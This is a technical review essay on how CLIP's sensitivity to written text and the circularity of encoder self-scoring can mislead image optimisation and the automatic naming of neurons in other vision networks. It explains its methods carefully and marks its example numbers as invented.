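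It is less certain how often that link produces a visibly sexual picture. Kazemi and colleagues found sexual words near one actress's name in the text embeddings. If the search moves an image towards that name, a CLIP-based checker might flag the image for its position in the embedding space, even if a person would see nothing sexual in it. The researchers also point out that a problem found by generating images with CLIP may not appear in CLIP's normal uses.

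### An encoder judging its own picture

If someone optimises an image for "pharmacy" and then ranks anchors with the same encoder, "pharmacy" will almost certainly come near the top, because the optimisation raised that score over hundreds or thousands of steps. The readout confirms that the optimisation worked, but it can't show that the image looks like a pharmacy rather than noise.

Croce and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. For each of 100 photographs from COCO, they optimised a new image until its embedding matched the photograph's. The target was an image embedding instead of a text embedding, but the circularity is the same. They then compared each pair of images using other encoders, including DINO, a language-free encoder, and FARE and TeCoA, two versions of CLIP made robust against small pixel changes and named after their training methods.

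| Encoder that shaped the image | Judged by plain CLIP | By FARE | By TeCoA | By DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| FARE | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| TeCoA | 0.64 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| DINO | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

Each encoder gave almost perfect scores to the images optimised against it. Plain CLIP's images looked like noise to people, and their average cosine similarity to the originals, measured with DINO, was only 0.07. So a score of 0.99 from the encoder used to optimise an image is almost no evidence of what the image shows.

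An encoder closely related to the one used to optimise an image can also score that image too highly. FARE and TeCoA both started from the same CLIP model, and their images scored 0.94 and 0.96 on each other's encoders but 0.49 or less on DINO. Related encoders can also disagree. The noise optimised with plain CLIP scored only 0.34 on FARE, even though FARE started from that model. The scales also differ between encoders. Everything in the table scored at least 0.64 on TeCoA, so its scores mean little without a baseline, such as its average cosine between unrelated photographs.

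Kazemi and colleagues tested for gender bias by using one CLIP model to make 100 images matching "A successful student in university" and a second CLIP model to classify each image as a man or a woman. The second model labelled 98 of them "man". It always labelled images of nurses, kindergarten teachers and midwives "woman", and almost always labelled images of firefighters, construction workers and mechanics "man".

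In a control where the prompt specified the gender, the second model's answer agreed with it in more than 99% of cases, even for male nurses and female firefighters, so the model could detect gender in these images when the prompt determined it. But with a neutral prompt, an image may show a person of no clear gender, and the second model still had to choose. If it had learned the same stereotype from similar data, it could answer "man" because of the university setting. People, or a model trained on different data, would be better judges. The test is fairly good evidence that CLIP models associate these prompts with a gender, but weaker evidence that the pictures show one.

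### Robust encoders and letters

Two papers from 2025 produced much clearer images directly from CLIP-type encoders. Croce and colleagues changed the encoder. Their FARE training starts from an existing image encoder $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ and adjusts a copy, $\phi$, to reduce

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2 .$$

For each training photograph $x$, this method finds the change $\delta$, limited to 4 out of 255 per pixel, that moves the new embedding furthest from the original one, and then trains the copy of the encoder to resist it. After this training, a search that starts from a grey image can no longer raise the cosine much with invisible speckle, so it has to produce larger structures. With the robust encoders, 500 steps without any altered copies of the image gave recognisable paintings, public figures and scenes, while plain CLIP gave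 mostly noise.

Croce and colleagues don't discuss lettering in the images they made from text, but their reconstructions of photographs from embeddings did recover small details such as text. This makes sense because FARE trains its copy of the encoder to keep the original embedding of every photograph, including whatever the writing contributed to it. FARE protects against changes too small to notice, whereas a written word is large and easy to see, so there is no reason to expect a FARE-trained encoder to stop matching a word written in an image to that word.

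In the other paper, *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) kept ordinary encoders and changed how the search represents a picture. They write the image as a sum of layers at different resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224:

$$x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

$P_r$ is the layer at resolution $r$, and tanh keeps pixel values within the permitted range. The search adjusts all the layers at once, so a change in one coarse layer can alter a whole region, which favours broad shapes over fine speckle. With 32 shifted and noisy copies per step and three CLIP encoders, 100 steps were enough to produce coherent images of volcanoes, cityscapes and flags.

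Lettering was still a problem. Fort and Whitaker write that they had to prevent CLIP from spelling out the content of the picture. They did so with a second prompt, "Optical Character Recognition", which they gave a negative weight. If $t$ is the embedding of the wanted prompt and $o$ that of the second one, the search raises

$$u\cdot t-w\,(u\cdot o)=u\cdot(t-w\,o).$$

Suppose adding letters raises the cosine with the wanted prompt by 0.05 and the cosine with "Optical Character Recognition" by 0.10. If the second cosine is subtracted with a weight of 0.3, the letters still increase the total by 0.02. At 0.6, they lower it by 0.01, so removing them would improve the score. The cosine changes are invented, but Fort and Whitaker used a weight of 0.3 for most of their pictures and 0.6 for the volcano and a view of Cambridge.

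The negative prompt changes the optimisation target, as the right-hand side shows. The resulting picture no longer shows what the encoder places nearest to the original prompt, so the absence of letters isn't evidence that the encoder has stopped responding to written text. The negative prompt could also remove writing that belongs in the scene, such as the word on a stop sign.

Using several encoders doesn't solve the problem either. It can cancel out the quirks of a single model, but Fort and Whitaker's three encoders were all CLIP models of the same design, and all three probably respond to written text. The paper gives no count of how often letters appeared without the negative prompt. It shows that lettering persisted with a method from 2025, but the main encoders were older designs, so it gives little evidence of how often newer ones such as SigLIP 2 would produce lettering.

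### When the score becomes a reward

The same shortcut can affect the training of an image generator. Black and colleagues reported in 2023 that diffusion models tuned on a reward from a vision-language model learned to write the requested number into the picture. Tuning changes the generator's weights instead of a single image, so the shortcut can carry over to new pictures.

The reward also comes from a model that can do more than compare two embeddings, but the weakness is much the same. If a written "six" makes the model score a picture as if it contained six animals, the generator can get the reward by drawing the word, which may be easier than drawing the right number of animals. A detector that located and counted the animals wouldn't reward the word.

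## Using CLIP to name what other vision networks have learned

CLIP can mislead researchers who use it to describe another vision network, much as a reward model that responds to written words can mislead the training of an image generator. Image classifiers and language-free encoders have no text encoder, so their neurons and features come without names, and a person would have to look through thousands of pictures to name them. Text-to-concept, CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens automate this work with CLIP, which responds to written text that the other network may ignore.

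### Mapping features into CLIP's space

Canizales and colleagues use a fitted linear map to convert a classifier's features into CLIP's space. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, introduced this approach. They ran ImageNet's training images through each network $f$ and through CLIP's image encoder $g$, then fitted the matrix $W$ and offset $b$ by least squares:

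$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_x\|Wf(x)+b-g(x)\|_2^2 .$$

For a new picture, an ordinary text readout then uses $Wf(x)+b$ in place of the image embedding, with anchors such as "in a tree".

The map receives only the network's features, so it can't separate two pictures that the network represents identically. If the mapped features sort pictures correctly, the network's features must already contain the information that distinguishes them.

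Moayeri and colleagues tested this on networks with about 25 million parameters, trained only on ImageNet. On a test with 17 broad categories, vision transformers trained without labels chose the right category 85% of the time. Most of the networks also classified colours more accurately than the CLIP model that supplied the text anchors, so the map does more than reproduce CLIP's predictions.

Most of the networks barely beat chance at naming digits. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the networks may not have learned what distinguishes one digit from another, since this is of little use for ImageNet. But the map may also be partly responsible, because it was fitted on photographs in which the exact digit rarely matters. Fan and colleagues found useful information about text in language-free encoders trained on web images, so a failure here doesn't establish that a network cannot distinguish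 characters.

The evidence is less clear for attributes. Moayeri and colleagues used RIVAL10, a dataset of ten classes with 28 labelled attributes, and scored each attribute by its cosine with the mapped features of a ResNet-50. A random picture with an attribute outscored a random picture without it about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. However, attributes and classes are closely linked in this dataset. A linear classifier given only the true attribute labels identified the class 94.5% of the time. Much of the 80% could therefore come from recognising the class, which would fit Kazmierczak and colleagues' finding that "beak" scores about the same whether or not the beak is visible.

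The map can also turn a vector inside the network into words. An ImageNet classifier has one weight vector per class, and Moayeri and colleagues mapped these vectors into CLIP's space and used the language model GPT-2 to produce one word for each. Crowdworkers saw a collage of pictures from the class and judged whether the word was relevant. Across three networks, they judged 92% to 95% of the words relevant. The test is lenient, since "bird" would be relevant to every bird species in ImageNet.

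### Matching a neuron's activations to a word

CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2023, names single neurons without fitting a map. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, describe how it works:

1. Choose a set of probe images and a vocabulary. Compute CLIP's similarity between every image and every word.
2. Run the same images through the network under study and record how strongly each neuron responds.
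3. Give each neuron the word whose pattern of CLIP scores best matches the neuron's pattern of activations.

The usual measure of the match is a soft form of pointwise mutual information, which is high when a word is much more probable for the neuron's top images than it is in general:

$$\mathrm{score}(c,k)=\sum_{D}\log\big[1+p(D\in B_k)\,(p(c\mid D)-1)\big]-\lambda\log p(c).$$

Here $B_k$ is the set of images that strongly activate neuron $k$, and $p(D\in B_k)$ is the degree to which image $D$ belongs to it. CLIP provides $p(c\mid D)$, the probability of word $c$ given image $D$. An image adds $\log p(c\mid D)$ to the score if it certainly belongs to the set, and nothing if it certainly doesn't. The last term counteracts hubs by lowering the score of words that are probable for all images.

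In a user study by Oikarinen and Weng, about 55% to 80% of the descriptions fitted, and about 20% to 30% of the neurons had no simple description. Dorszewski and colleagues applied the method to every layer of four vision transformers, using 113,305 probe images and 20,000 common words. Labels in early layers were mostly colours and textures. In the first layer of one transformer, 19 neurons were labelled "green". Labels for objects, animals and plants became more common in later layers.

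They kept only labels that scored above their layer's average, which left just over 40% of the 768 neurons in a typical layer. This makes layers and models easier to compare, but a cutoff at the average keeps a sizeable share of the labels even in a layer where most of them are wrong.

### Averaging the top images

SemanticLens, from Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), starts with the pictures that activate a neuron or other component most strongly. It embeds them with a CLIP-type encoder and averages the embeddings. *From What to How*, which uses the same labelling step, gives the score of text $t$ for component $j$ as

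$$s_j(t)=\cos(\bar x_j,t)-\cos(\bar x_j,t_{\text{empty}}),$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the average embedding and $t_{\text{empty}}$ is the embedding of an empty prompt. The text with the highest score becomes the label. Researchers can also search in the other direction, by fixing a text such as "watermark" and ranking all the components by their scores.

The second cosine is the same for every text, so subtracting it doesn't change which label comes first for a given component. It only helps judge whether the best label is good. A hub therefore keeps its advantage, which subtracting each anchor's own average would remove.

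Averaging the embeddings of the top pictures cancels much of what differs between them and keeps what they share. This is useful if they share only one thing. If they share an object and a printed word, the average keeps both, and the label depends on whether CLIP gives more weight to the object or the word.

### A blue-hull neuron named "sale"

Suppose that a ship classifier has a neuron that responds to blue hulls. The probe images include photographs from a boat dealer, who prints "sale" across every picture of a blue boat. Another neuron in the same classifier responds to the dealer's watermark and ignores the boat. With invented numbers:

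| Picture | Hull neuron | Watermark neuron | CLIP's cosine with "sale" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue hull with "sale" | 9 | 9 | 0.29 |
| Blue hull, no writing | 9 | 0 | 0.17 |
| White hull with "sale" | 0 | 9 | 0.28 |
| White hull, no writing | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

If the probe set contains only blue hulls with the word "sale" and white hulls without it, the hull neuron and the watermark neuron have identical activations. CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens must then give them the same label, because both methods depend only on the activations and on CLIP's embeddings of the pictures. The label "sale" is false for the hull neuron, though it fits the watermark neuron. It comes from CLIP, whose embeddings reflect written text, and the classifier may have learned nothing about the word. A better similarity measure wouldn't help, because the probe set has no pictures that distinguish the neurons.

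CLIP-Dissect's correction for common words can make the error larger. If CLIP gives "sale" a probability of 0.6 and "boat" 0.3 on each of three top images, and their overall probabilities are 0.001 and 0.02, then the score for "sale" is 2.1 higher than the score for "boat" before the correction and 5.1 higher after it (with $\lambda=1$). The gap grows because "sale" is the rarer word.

Text-to-concept can make the same mistake through its map. In a network with a single on-off feature, least squares would send the feature to the average CLIP embedding of pictures where it is on, minus the average where it is off. If the blue hulls used for fitting have "sale" written on them, this difference points partly towards "sale". The feature then raises the score of "sale" even for a boat with no writing on it. A real network may have other features that predict the word better, and the map may assign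 the word to those instead.

The example is plausible because Hufe and colleagues found watermarks and copyright tags in ordinary ImageNet pictures. Dorszewski and colleagues' labels include "fujifilm" and "firefox". The label "fujifilm" would fit a neuron that responds to the brand's lettering, to cameras, or to some visual quality of the photographs that carry the name.

### Failures among CLIP's own components

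*From What to How* examines components inside CLIP itself, using sparse autoencoders with 30,000 components trained on the final class token of several CLIP vision transformers. At most 64 components were active for any one picture. Some clearly responded to writing, including components for watermarks, image captions and the shape shared by the letter O and the digit 0. The paper found these by searching for strongly active components that no class name from ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, described well. So a component that detects watermarks can also get a wrong label if the vocabulary contains only object names.

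The study then measured how much each component contributes to the cosine $y$ between a picture and a class name. It estimated the drop in $y$ from switching the component off by multiplying its activation by a gradient:

$$R_j=y-y\big|_{a_j=0}\approx a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}.$$

To find failures, the researchers looked at ImageNet pictures that scored high for a class they didn't belong to. They flagged a component if its contribution was more than three standard deviations above its average for real members of the class, then inspected the flagged components by hand. Most of the 232 cases involved ambiguous language. The table also shows how much AUROC improved with better wording. AUROC is the chance, on a scale from 0 to 1, that a real class member scores higher than a misleading picture.

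| Source of the failure | Cases | Gain from templates | Gain from fuller class names | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings ("crane") | 76 | 0.020 | 0.135 | 0.151 |
| Compound nouns ("Egyptian cat") | 78 | −0.001 | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| Written text in the picture | 21 | 0.063 | 0.068 | 0.117 |
| Spurious visual correlations | 57 | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

Ambiguous words and compound nouns account for two thirds of the cases, and neither requires written text in the image. When CLIP names another network's neurons, a label such as "crane" can therefore mislead a reader who thinks of the wrong meaning. Using templates and fuller names together helped with written text, possibly because the written word then matches a smaller part of the prompt. Neither helped with spurious correlations, which aren't caused by the wording.

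The 21 cases with written text are failures of CLIP as a classifier, found with a particular threshold and a check by hand, so they don't indicate how often writing causes wrong labels on other networks. Counting those wrong labels would require neurons in a different network whose true triggers are known.

### Checking more than the top images

The usual way to validate a label is to show people the neuron's top images and ask whether the label fits. The label "sale" would pass this test for the hull neuron, since every top image contains the word. The test doesn't include pictures that contain the word but don't activate the neuron, or pictures that activate it without containing the word.

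Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead estimated the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the named concept over the whole ImageNet validation set:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\sigma_c}.$$

$a_i$ is the activation on picture $i$, $c_i$ is the probability that the concept is present, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the averages and standard deviations. Having people label every picture would have cost about $600 per label. The researchers instead sampled more often from pictures where both the activation and SigLIP's estimate of the concept were far from average, then reweighted the results to correct for this. They reached a similar error with about one-thirtieth as many pictures.

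Crowdworkers judged labels from five naming methods for 100 random neurons in each of two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Two workers judged 90 pictures for each label. Averaged over both networks and two ways of combining the judgements, the correlation was 0.19 for Linear Explanations, the best method, and 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect. The other three methods, two of them based on large language models, scored about 0.12. These values are low compared with the 55% to 80% of CLIP-Dissect labels that fitted in the earlier user study. A label can fit a neuron's strongest activations but describe the rest poorly.

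The scores depend partly on SigLIP. Crowdworkers were wrong about 13% of the time, so Oikarinen and colleagues combined their answers with a prior estimate from SigLIP of whether the concept was present. When the two workers disagree, their answers cancel out and the probability equals the prior. Two positive answers give a probability of 31% with a fixed prior of 1%, and 99.8% with a SigLIP prior of 90%.

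The SigLIP prior raised Linear Explanations' score on the vision transformer from 0.15 to 0.24. This version of the method also chooses its labels with SigLIP, so the evaluation may be biased towards it. With the fixed prior, it still scored 0.03 higher than CLIP-Dissect on both networks, though the standard errors were between 0.01 and 0.02. A SigLIP prior could also affect the "sale" case by assigning a boat without writing a higher or lower probability of being for sale.

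Correlation would expose the false label only if the dataset contained the right pictures and someone tried a better label. A dataset of 1,000 pictures might contain 20 blue hulls with the word "sale", 20 without it, 20 other pictures with the word, and 940 with neither. If the neuron responds equally to all blue hulls and to nothing else, the label "sale" has a correlation of 0.48 and "blue hull" has a correlation of 1. The false label still scores far above the average for the best published method, so a good score alone doesn't show that a label is right.

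### Whether the named concept changes the prediction

A label can also fail to explain a prediction because it describes something in the picture that the classifier doesn't use. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives the example of a cat on a sofa. When text-to-concept was used to explain the prediction "cat", it returned "cushions", because it compares texts with all the information the features contain about the picture.

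Their own method, TEXTER, first finds the six neurons or sparse features that contribute most to the prediction. It then optimises a picture to activate them, maps the classifier's features for that picture into CLIP's space, and looks for the nearest text. For the cat, the nearest text was "whisker spots".

The researchers ran the optimised pictures through the classifier again to check that they preserved the basis of the prediction. For one vision transformer, the classifier ranked the original class first for 99% of the pictures when TEXTER used a sparse autoencoder, compared with 11% without it. For a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, the autoencoder lowered the figure from 79% to 48%. In the main comparison of the texts, TEXTER scored better than text-to-concept on all five networks, but the score measured how well each text matched TEXTER's own optimised pictures, which clearly favours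 TEXTER.

In a later paper, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, tested each text by its effect on the classifier. Their method, FaithTrace, finds the direction in the classifier's features that most increases the mapped features' cosine with text $t$:

$$v_t=\nabla_z\cos(Wz+b,\,t),\qquad I_c(t)=\nabla_z g_c(z)\cdot\frac{v_t}{\|v_t\|}.$$

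Here $z$ is the feature vector, and $g_c$ is the classifier's score for class $c$ before the softmax. A small step towards the text raises this score if $I_c(t)$ is positive and lowers it if $I_c(t)$ is negative.

For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the methods chose from 130 descriptions written by a language model and a vision-language model. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which the top-ranked description had a negative effect on the predicted class.

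| Network | Random description | Text-to-concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.0% | 43.8% | 30.9% | 3.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 39.0% | 25.4% | 3.6% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 35.4% | 29.9% | 2.3% |
| Vision transformer | 62.1% | 42.1% | 27.4% | 0.7% |
| DINO vision transformer | 78.7% | 48.7% | 62.5% | 4.2% |

FaithTrace ranks texts by the quantity in the table, so its low percentages are almost guaranteed. The text-to-concept figures are more informative. In more than a third of cases, the text nearest to the picture pushed the classifier away from its prediction.

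However, most of the random descriptions had a negative effect even though the language models wrote them to suit the predicted class, which raises a doubt about the measure. The modality gap could be responsible. A step towards any text also moves the mapped features towards the region where text embeddings lie, and this movement may lower the class score whatever the text means. Subtracting the average text embedding from each description's embedding would test this.

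FaithTrace can reveal unwanted cues when the map is accurate. For example, one network mistook a jay for a little blue heron. Text-to-concept and TEXTER returned phrases that fit almost any bird, while FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat". Most training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands.

But the test probably wouldn't expose the "sale" error, because it uses the same fitted map that produced the false label. If that map connects the hull feature with "sale", a step towards "sale" increases the hull feature, which raises the score for "ship", and the false label passes.

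Erasing concepts has this weakness too. Canizales and colleagues look for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve a prediction when all others are erased, and the smallest sets whose erasure changes it. For some correctly classified ships, keeping "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction. Testing sets can also show that two concepts matter together when neither matters alone. But the concept vectors come from CLIP's text encoder, and erasing "sale" could remove part of the hull feature and change the prediction, which would make the word appear necessary to a classifier that had never responded to it.

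### Making new pictures from the description

A stronger test is to use the label to predict how a neuron will respond to images that were not used to choose the label. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) did this for 438 neurons in V1, an early visual area of the macaque monkey cortex, and 205 in V4, a later one. They used digital twins, which are networks trained to predict each neuron's recorded responses to images.

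1. The twin predicted each neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, and the researchers took the 15 strongest and the 15 weakest.
2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a chat model with image input, wrote detailed captions for these pictures and summarised what seemed to excite or suppress the neuron.
3. The image generator Imagen 4.0 made new pictures from prompts based on the summary.
4. The twin predicted the neuron's response to the new pictures.

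For 96.1% of V4 neurons, pictures meant to excite the neuron drove its response above the 95th percentile of its responses to natural images. Random ImageNet pictures did so for about 10%. Pictures meant to suppress the neuron drove its response below the 5th percentile for 97.6% of V4 neurons, but only 56% of V1 neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest that language may be poorly suited to describing what suppresses a V1 neuron.

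The results are good evidence that each description contains something its neuron responds to, but weaker evidence that the description is exact. A picture generated from a long description can excite the neuron even if only one of the described features matters. The researchers also adjusted the position, size and orientation of the pictures to suit each neuron, which makes strong responses easier to get. All the responses to the new pictures are predictions from the twin, not new recordings from monkeys.

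For the hull neuron, the prompt "The word 'sale' in large letters" would produce pictures that don't activate the neuron, so the test would reveal the error. "A blue boat with a sale sign" would produce pictures that do activate it, which would seem to confirm that the sign matters, so each prompt has to name only one candidate feature.

Lad and colleagues also checked the captions by generating a picture from each one and comparing it with the original using DINOv3. The matched pairs were much more similar than pairs of unrelated pictures. Since DINOv3 is an encoder trained without language, this similarity can't come from a learned link between a printed word and the thing it names. But a caption that left out a small "sale" sign could still produce a very similar boat, so the check is better at confirming a caption's main content than at finding missing lettering.

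### Changing the hull and the word separately

The most direct way to test the "sale" label is to run all four kinds of picture in the table above through the network under study. Someone could start with the neuron's top images, then paint over the word in one copy, recolour the hull white in another, and do both in a third. The hull neuron stays active when the word is gone and becomes inactive when the hull is white, while the watermark neuron does the opposite. Painting over an equal area elsewhere in the picture would show whether the paint itself affects the response.

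CLIP isn't used to measure the result, so its sensitivity to written text can't affect the measurement. The edits can also refine a correct label. If the watermark neuron responds just as strongly when "sale" is changed to "open" or a string of random letters, "printed text" describes the neuron better than "sale".

*From What to How* includes a similar edit, but to colour instead of writing. The researchers trained a linear classifier on embeddings from a medical version of CLIP to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. Two of the most influential components seemed to respond to a red or pink tint, which made the classifier less likely to predict melanoma. When the researchers made the photographs redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. This test confirmed that the tint affected the classifier's predictions, without relying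 on the components' labels.

Masking could also provide the missing count of wrong labels. Researchers could name every neuron in a network with CLIP-Dissect, then paint over the text in copies of the probe images and recompute CLIP's scores on those copies, while keeping the neurons' original activations. Any label that changed might be a case of the "sale" error. Some of the original labels would have been right, as with the watermark neuron, so researchers would also need to measure how the neurons themselves respond to the masked copies.

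A language-free encoder can help find cases worth editing, as DINOv2 did in *Label-Free Localization* when repeated words distorted CLIP's measure of picture similarity. If the top images look alike to DINOv2 because they all show boats, a label that names only a printed word is suspect. But this check is also biased. With the dealer's photographs, the top images of both neurons would look alike to DINOv2 because they show boats, and anyone who relied on it would rename the watermark neuron "boat". A more varied probe set would separate the two neurons, because the watermark would also appear on cars and furniture, and the watermark neuron's top images would no longer look alike.
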